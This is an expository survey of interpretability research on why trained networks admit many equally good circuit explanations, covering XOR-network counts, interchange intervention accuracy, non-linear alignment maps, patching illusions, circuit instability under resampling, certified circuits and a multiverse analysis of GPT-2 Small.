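In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted explanations in trained networks. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations made of logic gates, using two methods that researchers also apply to larger models.

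One way to explain the network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed. 85 circuits gave the same output as the full network on every input.

They then interpreted each of these perfect circuits layer by layer. For every neuron, they looked for a threshold that would turn its activations into 0s and 1s, so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on the values they had already assigned to the neurons feeding it. Such a mapping is consistent if running the neurons and then converting their activations gives the same values as converting first and then applying the gates. The perfect circuits averaged 535.8 consistent mappings each, or 45,543 in total.

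The other way is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The standard score for this is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which takes four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the neurons that are supposed to hold a certain variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on another input, the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
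3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, giving the variable its value from the source while everything else comes from the base.
4. Compare the two outputs. IIA is the share of base and source pairs for which they match.

In the two-pathway network, a natural algorithm stores the input in one variable and copies it to the output. If we assume that A alone holds the variable, IIA is 3/4. The algorithm and the network disagree when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because the algorithm outputs 0 while B keeps the network's output at 1. If we assume that A and B together hold the variable, IIA is 1.

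For the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues picked two algorithms by hand and tried every way of assigning their variables to sets of neurons. They found 159 mappings with perfect IIA, excluding those that another mapping subsumed. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so the test did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was implemented.

They repeated the two searches on networks trained to compute various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the circuit search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

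Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of perfect explanations. The decline was significant up to four gates, with no clear change after that. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its first part, with layers of 784, 128, 128 and 3 units, was too big for a full search, so they searched only the last part, with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1. That part contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Joining any of them to the whole first part gives a perfect circuit for the complete network, so the complete network has at least 3,209 too. This result gives little idea of how many perfect circuits a language model contains, because the part they searched was only slightly bigger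 than the XOR network and telling 0s from 1s is easy.

### How many of these explanations really differ

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition also covers explanations that predict the same result for every test. Several features of the searches make the counts large whether or not the network has many mechanisms.

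The circuit test is easy to pass. XOR has only four input combinations, so a two-input gate chosen at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so the effect does not require training.

One perfect circuit can also contain another. If the network has five spare connections that never change the result, an analyst can add any combination of the five, or none, to a perfect circuit and count 32 perfect circuits. In the two-pathway network, one of the three tied circuits was the other two combined.

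Many of the interpretations differ only in where they put a threshold. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and listed all 24 interpretations of one circuit. In 12 of them, one first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (0 only when both inputs are 1) and its neighbour is a NOR gate (1 only when both inputs are 0), and in the other 12 the roles are reversed. Each neuron can be read as either gate because its activation has three levels, falling as more of the inputs are 1. A low threshold separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the rest, which gives NAND, while a high threshold separates the case where both are 0, which gives NOR. For one of the neurons, these thresholds are −0.003 and 0.321. An explanation that allowed three values per neuron would not require a choice between the two readings.

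Other differences are only a matter of naming. When Méloux and colleagues searched the same network by algorithm, they tried 56 XOR formulas and found 12 perfect mappings, which belonged to 4 of the formulas. One formula is "at least one, and not both", and another is "not (both or neither)". These are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same neurons but swap which value counts as 1. All 12 mappings pair off this way, so there are six distinct mappings if we ignore naming.

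The drop from 114,230 interpretations to 12 mappings suggests that much of the multiplicity came from weak tests. A consistent mapping only has to describe the activations that occur when the network runs normally, while a mapping with perfect IIA also has to predict the effect of overwriting them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two searches allowed different kinds of formula.

Some of the redundancy is probably real. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more gates, they kept its hidden layers the same size, so there were still as many circuits to try for each gate, but the network had less spare capacity. The number of explanations fell, as we would expect if the spare capacity had held duplicate pathways. The rise with network size is weaker evidence, because a larger network has more circuits to try anyway.

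An analyst can check whether two rival explanations conflict by looking for an intervention on which they predict different outputs, and carrying it out. IIA does not do this automatically. It tests each explanation through the neurons that explanation names, so two explanations that name different neurons may both score perfectly without undergoing the same test. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that passed but did not compare them this way. Their 85 circuits support 85 claims of the form "this circuit is enough to compute XOR", which can all be true together, like the two sufficient reasons for approving a loan, but not 85 claims about how the full network computes it.

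### Maps flexible enough to fit a random network

IIA also depends on how the analyst is allowed to read variables from activations. A variable can be spread across many neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) first learns a rotation of a layer's activations and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates. Rotations are linear, which limits what DAS can find.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function in place of the rotation. They proved that, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs leave different activations in every layer and that, for each layer, every output can be produced by some setting of its activations. The others are that the possible inputs can be numbered one by one and that the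 algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

The reason is roughly that the function can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces different activations, so a flexible enough function can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables. After the swap, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The algorithm is then in the function that the analyst added, and may not be in the network at all.

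Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a function, since the proof shows only that one exists. They used Pythia language models on sentences like "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear function, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights. By the test in the previous section, a trained model with a perfect score would have a p-value of 1, because every random model does equally well. With linear functions, IIA came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

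The non-linear functions failed one test: IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the function's training data. The function had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to read their order. In a different task, where a small network compared pairs of inputs, IIA for one of the proposed algorithms stayed near 50% even with the non-linear function, probably because the function was still too small.

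Redundant circuits and unrestricted functions both make a task non-identifiable, but they need different remedies. Extra interventions resolved the overdetermination in the two-pathway network. Unrestricted functions instead cause underspecification, because the analyst allows so many explanations that some will fit whatever the network does. More interchange interventions cannot help, because the theorem already covers all of them. The analyst has to allow fewer explanations, for example by considering only linear functions.

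The restriction to linear functions also needs justification, because it assumes that networks store information in linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. An analyst who allows only linear functions may miss these concepts, but allowing nonlinear functions may lead her to find algorithms that the network does not implement. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks and recommend deciding case by case. Whichever functions she allows, she can at least test her method on networks with random weights and on unseen names.

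### A patch through a dormant pathway

Linear methods can also give two answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third value, h₃, seems to carry the input to the output. If the input is 1 and an analyst replaces h₃ with its value from a run on 5, the output becomes 5. She gets the same result by patching along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. h₁ + h₂ is 1 for an input of 1 and 5 for an input of 5, so the patch adds 2 to each value. This gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

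Both explanations therefore have perfect IIA. But h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is always 0 when the network runs normally. The value of h₁ differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to switch on h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. To detect it, they remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, they suspect an illusion.

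Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this test also rejects h₃. By their calculation, removing the part of h₃ that cannot affect the output leaves a patch that gives 1.8 instead of 5. They got 1.8 because they did not rescale the remaining direction to unit length. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which makes it look better than h₃. With rescaling, both directions give 5, so neither version of the test picks out h₃ in this network.

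The two sides disagree less about this example than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden values would give the illusory direction the role that h₃ now has, so the distinction between the two is artificial here. Wu and colleagues see two abstractions of one network, much as an analyst could trace the result of x − x + x to either positive x.

In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, so the distinction is easier to defend. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. They used DAS to find two directions that seemed to carry the order of the names. One was in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They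 then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders to try to make the model choose the wrong name.

| What they patched | Average fall in the model's preference for the right name | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
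| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the names. Wu and colleagues read the 4.2% as a failure to find anything, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that flips are the wrong measure. Several components contribute to the choice of name, so removing nearly half of the preference through one of them is a large effect.

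A more informative result than either of these numbers is that replacing all the layer's activations slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, this should have pushed the model towards the wrong name. The patch along one direction works only if the rest of the layer keeps its old values. The layer may hold two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

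Méloux and colleagues regard the dispute as settled once each side states its goals, since a direction that lets people predict and change the output is useful whether or not the model normally relies on it. Stating goals resolves part of the dispute, but not the disagreement over whether 4.2% is a finding.

### Whether there has to be one explanation

Realists make the strongest claim that there is one right explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structure it has learned. Another explanation that matches the network's outputs is faithful, in their sense, only to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

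On this view, 85 perfect circuits show only that zero circuit error is too easy to achieve. The stricter standard rejects {A} in the two-pathway network without any intervention, because {A} assumes that B is 0, but B is 1 whenever the input is 1. The standard is harder to apply to the XOR network, where a neuron with three levels of activation matches neither a NAND gate nor a NOR gate exactly. If the realist demands a closer match, the explanation has to include more of the network's detail and may become too complicated to be useful.

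Pragmatists judge explanations by how well they predict and control a system. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is convenient. If two explanations of a network agree on every intervention anyone could perform, a pragmatist thinks choosing between them would reveal nothing more.

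Choosing the simplest explanation does not always settle the disagreement. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether a completely different account should be rejected because it has one more node. In Makelov and colleagues' three-value network, h₃ and its rival are equally simple because each is a single direction. Simplicity seems to help more when it limits the functions used to read a network, as with Sutter and colleagues' linear functions. Even there, the reason to trust the linear functions is that they fitted the trained model much better than the random models.

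The comparison with physics is also less reassuring when explanations agree only on the tests so far. Suppose the two-pathway network's behaviour is harmful and a developer wants to remove it. The circuit {A} has zero circuit error and is as small as any perfect circuit, so she deletes A, but the behaviour continues through B. A pragmatist who cares about control therefore has the same reason as a realist to force A and B separately before accepting either circuit.

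## Circuits that change when the data are resampled

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, so nobody can try every possible circuit. Researchers use a sample of prompts to estimate how much each connection matters, and keep the ones that matter most. A second sample gives slightly different estimates, so it may give a different circuit.

### From patching scores to a circuit

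The components of a language model are its attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge connects one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream.

Researchers measure the importance of an edge by patching. In one standard task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 45. Finding a circuit for this takes five steps:

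1. Run the model on this clean prompt and score its output, for example by the probability of numbers above 45 minus the probability of the rest.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with 1301 in place of 1345, and record what each component writes.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt. The change in the output score is that edge's effect.
4. Repeat this for every edge and every prompt, and average each edge's effects over the prompts.
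5. Keep the edges with the largest average effects, or all those above a cut-off.

Measuring every edge exactly takes two model runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 Small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates the result by multiplying the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the output score. It takes only two forward runs and one backward run to score every edge on a prompt. A gradient taken at one point can mislead if the output does not change linearly, so the variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts.

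ACDC, another common method, starts with the whole network and tests the edges in a fixed order, without using gradients. It permanently removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a threshold.

### Why a cut-off magnifies small differences

Suppose an edge's effect averages 0.11 over all the prompts an analyst might have used, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. She keeps every edge whose average effect in her sample is above 0.10. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The true average is only 0.2 standard errors above the cut-off, so she keeps the edge in about 58% of runs, and two runs on separate samples give different results for it nearly half the time. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, and she keeps the edge in about 98% of runs.

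The effect on the whole circuit depends on how many edges lie near the cut-off. Suppose 20 edges score far above it and another 40 are like this one, with independent errors. Two circuits found with 100 prompts each will share about 33 of the roughly 53 edges that appear in at least one circuit, for a Jaccard index of about 0.63. With 10,000 prompts each, the index is about 0.97. An error of 0.02 would hardly matter if the scores themselves were reported, but it can move an edge into or out of the circuit when a cut-off is applied.

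### Resampling in three language models

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores and circuits vary. They first computed the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 Small on the task with years and the task of choosing between Ana and Ben. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

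These figures are less extreme than those in the example above. With 100 prompts, the edge with a mean of 0.11 would stay in the circuit in about 97% of runs if its standard deviation were half its mean, and in about 82% if the two were equal. The approximation therefore makes a circuit less stable than exact scores would.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to see how circuits vary. For each task, they made 100 datasets by picking prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, and ran EAP-IG on each. They added a third task, subject–verb agreement, and two more models, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. They also tried newly generated datasets and reworded prompts. In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, and error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's output differs from the full model's.

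| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, rewording | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets | Error, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Years, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Names, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
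| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 | – |
| Verbs, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 | – |
| Verbs, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues infer from the averages that circuits are more sensitive to sampling than to changes in the data's wording or source. This is doubtful, because a bootstrap dataset should disturb an average about as much as a new dataset of the same size. Yet bootstrapping gives a much lower overlap, and Llama's error on the names task is 0.66 instead of 0.15. The experiments may have differed in another way, such as dataset size. The low average error for rewording is also misleading, because it leaves out the verb task, where Llama's circuits did badly. On the five rows that include rewording,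 the average error for new datasets is 0.16.

Several of these circuits are too inaccurate to count as valid answers. A circuit with an error of 0.66 gives a different output from the model on two thirds of the prompts, so a conflict between two such circuits is no evidence that the model has two mechanisms. Circuit size also affects the overlap scores. On the full dataset, the standard settings gave Llama a circuit of only seven edges for the names task. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of only 5/9, or 0.56. The perfect overlap for GPT-2 Small on verbs seems to come from a circuit with a single edge.

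For GPT-2 Small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around more than one value. The method might have been alternating between distinct circuits, but Méloux and colleagues point out that a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern. They don't treat instability as proof of non-identifiability, since better approximations and larger samples might remove some of it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They also found that circuits changed with the strength of the corruption and with the method's settings, and using more prompts would not fix either problem.

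### Better scores and separate templates

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) blame part of the instability on how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient, as if the value changed at a steady rate between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

In one of their examples, an edge's value rises by 1/3 in the first third of the path, by 1 in the middle third and by 1/3 in the last. The output rises by the same amount as the edge's value in the first and last thirds but doesn't respond in the middle third, so the edge raises the output by 2/3 in total. EAP-IG multiplies the edge's total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9, so it ranks this edge above one that raises the output by 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the edge's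 value in that step, adds the results and gets the correct 2/3. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG may not.

The experiments compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn from about 10,000, with different sentence templates kept separate, and the overlap between the four resulting circuits was measured. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. Checking faithfulness was necessary because a method that always returned the same edges would score a perfect overlap. The proof covers ranking edges correctly, not variation between samples, so only the experiments support the claim of better stability.

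Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of rewording to the model itself. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits. For GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

If an edge has an effect of 0.2 in one group of templates and none in the other, its average effect in an even mixture is 0.1, which describes neither group. More prompts make the estimate of this average more precise, but a dataset with a different mixture has a different average and so may give a different circuit.

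Wu and colleagues also swapped the circuits of two prompts. "The senators like to watch television shows and" needs a plural verb, while "The teachers the parent" needs a singular one, as in "The teachers the parent likes". The figures below are the probability of the right verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones.

| What they ran | "The senators like…" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
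| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Circuit found on this prompt | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Circuit found on the other prompt | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The circuit found on the first prompt favours the wrong verb on the second. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share about 164 edges, whereas random sets of these sizes would share about 17. Despite the limited overlap, the second prompt's circuit works fairly well on the first prompt. Wu and colleagues chose this single pair as an illustration, so it shows that swapping circuits can fail badly, but not how often.

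They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because a task can be worded in endlessly many ways. That would follow if new templates kept producing new circuits, but their verb templates fell into only two groups. They also tested whether the circuits would merge in sparse models, which are trained to have very few non-zero weights. Sparsity did not help in a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, where circuits from different templates overlapped by 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the most comparable ordinary one.

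### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that reflected word frequencies in the training data. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

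In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. An analyst with one circuit per band would not see the variation within bands, and might conclude that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. Across all five models, the gap between the two averages ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. It was statistically reliable, but only about 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of the overlap between repeated runs.

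Makou and colleagues then tested whether the structural differences affected what the circuits could do. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured accuracy on every condition. The gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition the added edges came from, depending on the model. Edges that did work specific to rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. Only 1–2% of the added edges turned up consistently in repeated runs. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy, and internal activations could be swapped between conditions.

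This negative result means little if the tests could not have found a difference, so Makou and colleagues checked them on small transformers trained to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. On the Pythia models, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage for a circuit's own band only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, so they might have missed a smaller one.

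The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation, because the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The smaller copying circuits still leave out something the model needs for rare words, even if it is not a separate mechanism.

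These results are compatible with the two groups of verb templates. Changing the frequency of the words does not change the sentence structure, whereas a new template can change which word the verb has to agree with.

### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for circuits that differ. They mostly studied what they call sheaves, which are circuits that still work when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero. This test is stricter than replacing those edges with values from a corrupted prompt, which still carry a lot of information about the sentence. The search rewards a sheaf for accuracy, for having few edges, and for leaving the rest of the network unable to do the task. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

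On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves that both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every sentence. One had 1,158 edges and the other had 1,289. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms that are active in normal operation, each able to support the task by itself.

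Their results give some reason for doubt. When they removed the first sheaf from the network, the rest chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, even though it still included 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges. In the two-pathway network of the previous section, by contrast, removing A leaves B working. Perhaps both sheaves need the 96 edges they share. Removing only those edges would test this. Or perhaps the second sheaf works only when all other edges are removed, in which case the search has assembled a circuit from the network's parts instead of finding one that the network uses.

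Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times from random starting points, without the penalty. The sheaves averaged 987 edges. Of the 6,560 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 20 appeared in all of them. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is a severe test, because an edge with a 90% chance of being found in each run has only a 12% chance of being found in all 20.

The few edges that do recur seem to matter. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in all 20 sheaves, and these 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three of them together were 86.7% accurate. When Chen and colleagues removed these three from the sheaves they had already found, accuracy fell to 52.3% on average. When they barred the search from using the three edges, it found no sheaf above 80% accuracy. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names ("Ana and Ben" or "Ben and Ana") and searched each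 group separately, they found accurate circuits without the three edges. Apparently, only a circuit that handles both orders needs them.

The number of rival circuits also depends on how strict the test is. With another search method, the two least similar circuits for the names task overlapped by 0.064 when the test required only a preference for the right name, and by 0.340 when it required matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Many circuits can make the same choice between two names without otherwise behaving like the model.

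A theoretical argument helps to explain this. Suppose 20 edges each add 1 to the score for the right name, and a total of 10 is enough to beat the wrong one. Any ten edges are then enough, which gives 184,756 possible sets, and some pairs of these sets share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, assuming among other things that the model behaves almost linearly near the inputs. As with the loan decisions, the different sets are compatible explanations.

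### Different circuits from the same data

The order in which ACDC considers edges can change the circuit it finds, even when the prompts, model and threshold stay the same. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of attention heads within each layer, because heads are numbered arbitrarily. When ACDC replaced the values on removed edges with values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them.

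The two-pathway network shows how this can happen. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A, because the output survives through B. It then keeps B, because nothing else carries the input to the output. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Neither result comes from sampling error, so more prompts would not change them.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

These causes predict different results when an analyst changes one thing at a time.

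| Cause of the disagreement | Find circuits on larger, separate samples | Find a circuit for each template | Run each circuit on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise near a cut-off | Overlap rises towards 1 | Overlap does not rise, unless the samples also grow | Outputs nearly match, if the borderline edges have little effect |
| Templates that use different circuits | Overlap rises only if the mixture of templates stays the same | Overlap is high within templates and low between them | Outputs differ on some prompts |
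| Several circuits that are each enough | Overlap can stay low if the search order or starting point varies | Overlap can stay low within a template | Outputs match |

The bootstrap estimates how unstable a circuit is at the present sample size, because its datasets are usually no larger than the original. It therefore does not replace the first test. The analyst has to collect more prompts to find out whether the instability shrinks.

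A researcher who swaps two circuits should compare their outputs on each prompt as well as their average accuracy. If each circuit is right on 90 of 100 prompts, they may fail on the same ten or on a different ten each, so both could be right on anywhere from 80 to 90 prompts. If a circuit's failures cluster in one template, that would suggest the circuit leaves out something the template needs.

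The usual faithfulness score can be misleading on single prompts. It divides the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts by the change in the full model's output, and a perfect score is 1. If the circuit's output changes by 0.6 and the model's by 0.8, the score is 0.75, which is 0.25 away from 1. If the changes are 0.21 and 0.01, they again differ by 0.2, but the score is 21, which is 20 away from 1. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed. On one prompt, the score's distance from 1 rose from 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit to about 80 with a larger one. The absolute difference between the two changes is easier to compare across prompts.

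A swap can also succeed because the test is too lenient. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges ACDC selected. Two circuits may then appear interchangeable because of edges that neither contains.

Even a strict swap can't show that two circuits are one mechanism. In the two-pathway network, {A} and {B} are separate pathways, yet each gives the right output on the other's prompts every time. Makou and colleagues have better grounds for claiming one mechanism, because most of their conditions shared a set of edges that accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. Chen and colleagues' two sheaves have much less in common.

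### What a guarantee of stability covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a way to make almost any circuit-finding method more stable. They run the method many times, each time on the dataset with a random set of examples deleted. Each run counts as a vote for the components it selects and against the rest. They keep a component if the share of votes for it exceeds a high threshold, and exclude it if the share against it exceeds the same threshold. Otherwise they treat the component as undecided and also leave it out of the circuit.

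The guarantee covers small changes to the dataset. Suppose an analyst deletes each example with probability 0.9 and keeps components with more than 95% of the votes. Someone then adds, removes or replaces five examples. The random deletion discards all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, in which case the old and new datasets give the same circuit. The change can therefore affect at most 41% of the votes. A component that had 95% keeps at least 54%, which is still a majority. Six changes could take it below half, so the guarantee stops at five.

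If the analyst repeated the whole procedure on the new dataset, a kept component could not become excluded, but it could become undecided, because with 54% of the votes it would no longer meet the 95% rule. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than the one Anani and colleagues describe, which is that the decision will not change.

The procedure also seems to improve circuits in practice. Certified circuits in image classifiers were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images unlike those used to find the circuits, and had up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges with equal or better accuracy. These figures are the best cases, but they suggest that unstable components often reflect chance features of the dataset. In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, for example, the procedure dropped a neuron that responded to birds and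 kept one that responded to teeth.

The accuracy results are evidence of how well the circuits work, but the guarantee is not, because it would also hold for a method that picked components in alphabetical order. An approximation that consistently overrates an edge can also cause that edge to be certified. A guarantee against five changed examples provides little evidence about a new template, which might change every prompt.

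Redundant pathways cause a different problem. If ACDC always tests A before B in the two-pathway network, it always keeps B. B then gets every vote, and the procedure certifies that B is in the circuit and A is not, even though A could still produce the output if B were deleted. If the order varies at random, A and B each get about half the votes. The procedure then leaves both undecided, and the circuit it returns cannot produce the output.

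## One language model analysed with thousands of defensible settings

Using different corrupted prompts, or testing edges in a different order, can change the circuit an analyst finds, even when the model stays the same. An analyst makes several such choices, which another competent analyst might make differently. *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint that Ajay Pravin Mahale published in August 2026, measures how often such differences change the conclusion. It covers one model, GPT-2 Small, and one task, choosing between two names in sentences like the one about Ana and Ben.

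### Multiverse analysis

Mahale took the design from psychology. A psychologist testing whether sleep improves memory has to decide which participants to exclude, how to score the memory test and which differences between people to adjust for. Two reasonable exclusion rules, three scoring methods and four sets of adjustments give 24 possible analyses. If she tries several and reports only one that gives a significant result, readers can't tell that the others failed. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned in 2011 that such undisclosed flexibility lets researchers present almost anything as significant. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs all the defensible combinations and reports every result.

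A multiverse analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on the researcher's choices. If 18 of 24 analyses find an effect, this does not make the effect 75% likely, because all 24 use the same data and some may be better than others. Mahale calculates no p-values across the analyses because they form a planned grid, not a random sample.

### Seven choices and one fixed rule

The study varies seven choices, with every option taken from published software.

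| Choice | What it decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | Which output score to use when ranking edges | 6 |
| Ablation | What replaces the value of a removed edge | 7 |
| Corruption | Which altered prompts supply the replacement values | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | How to judge a circuit | 4 |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must score | 3 |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 2 |
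| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 |

Two of the seven ablations do not use corrupted prompts, so ablation and corruption combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. The grid therefore has 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 analyses. Mahale had planned a seventh discovery objective, but selecting it always crashed the software.

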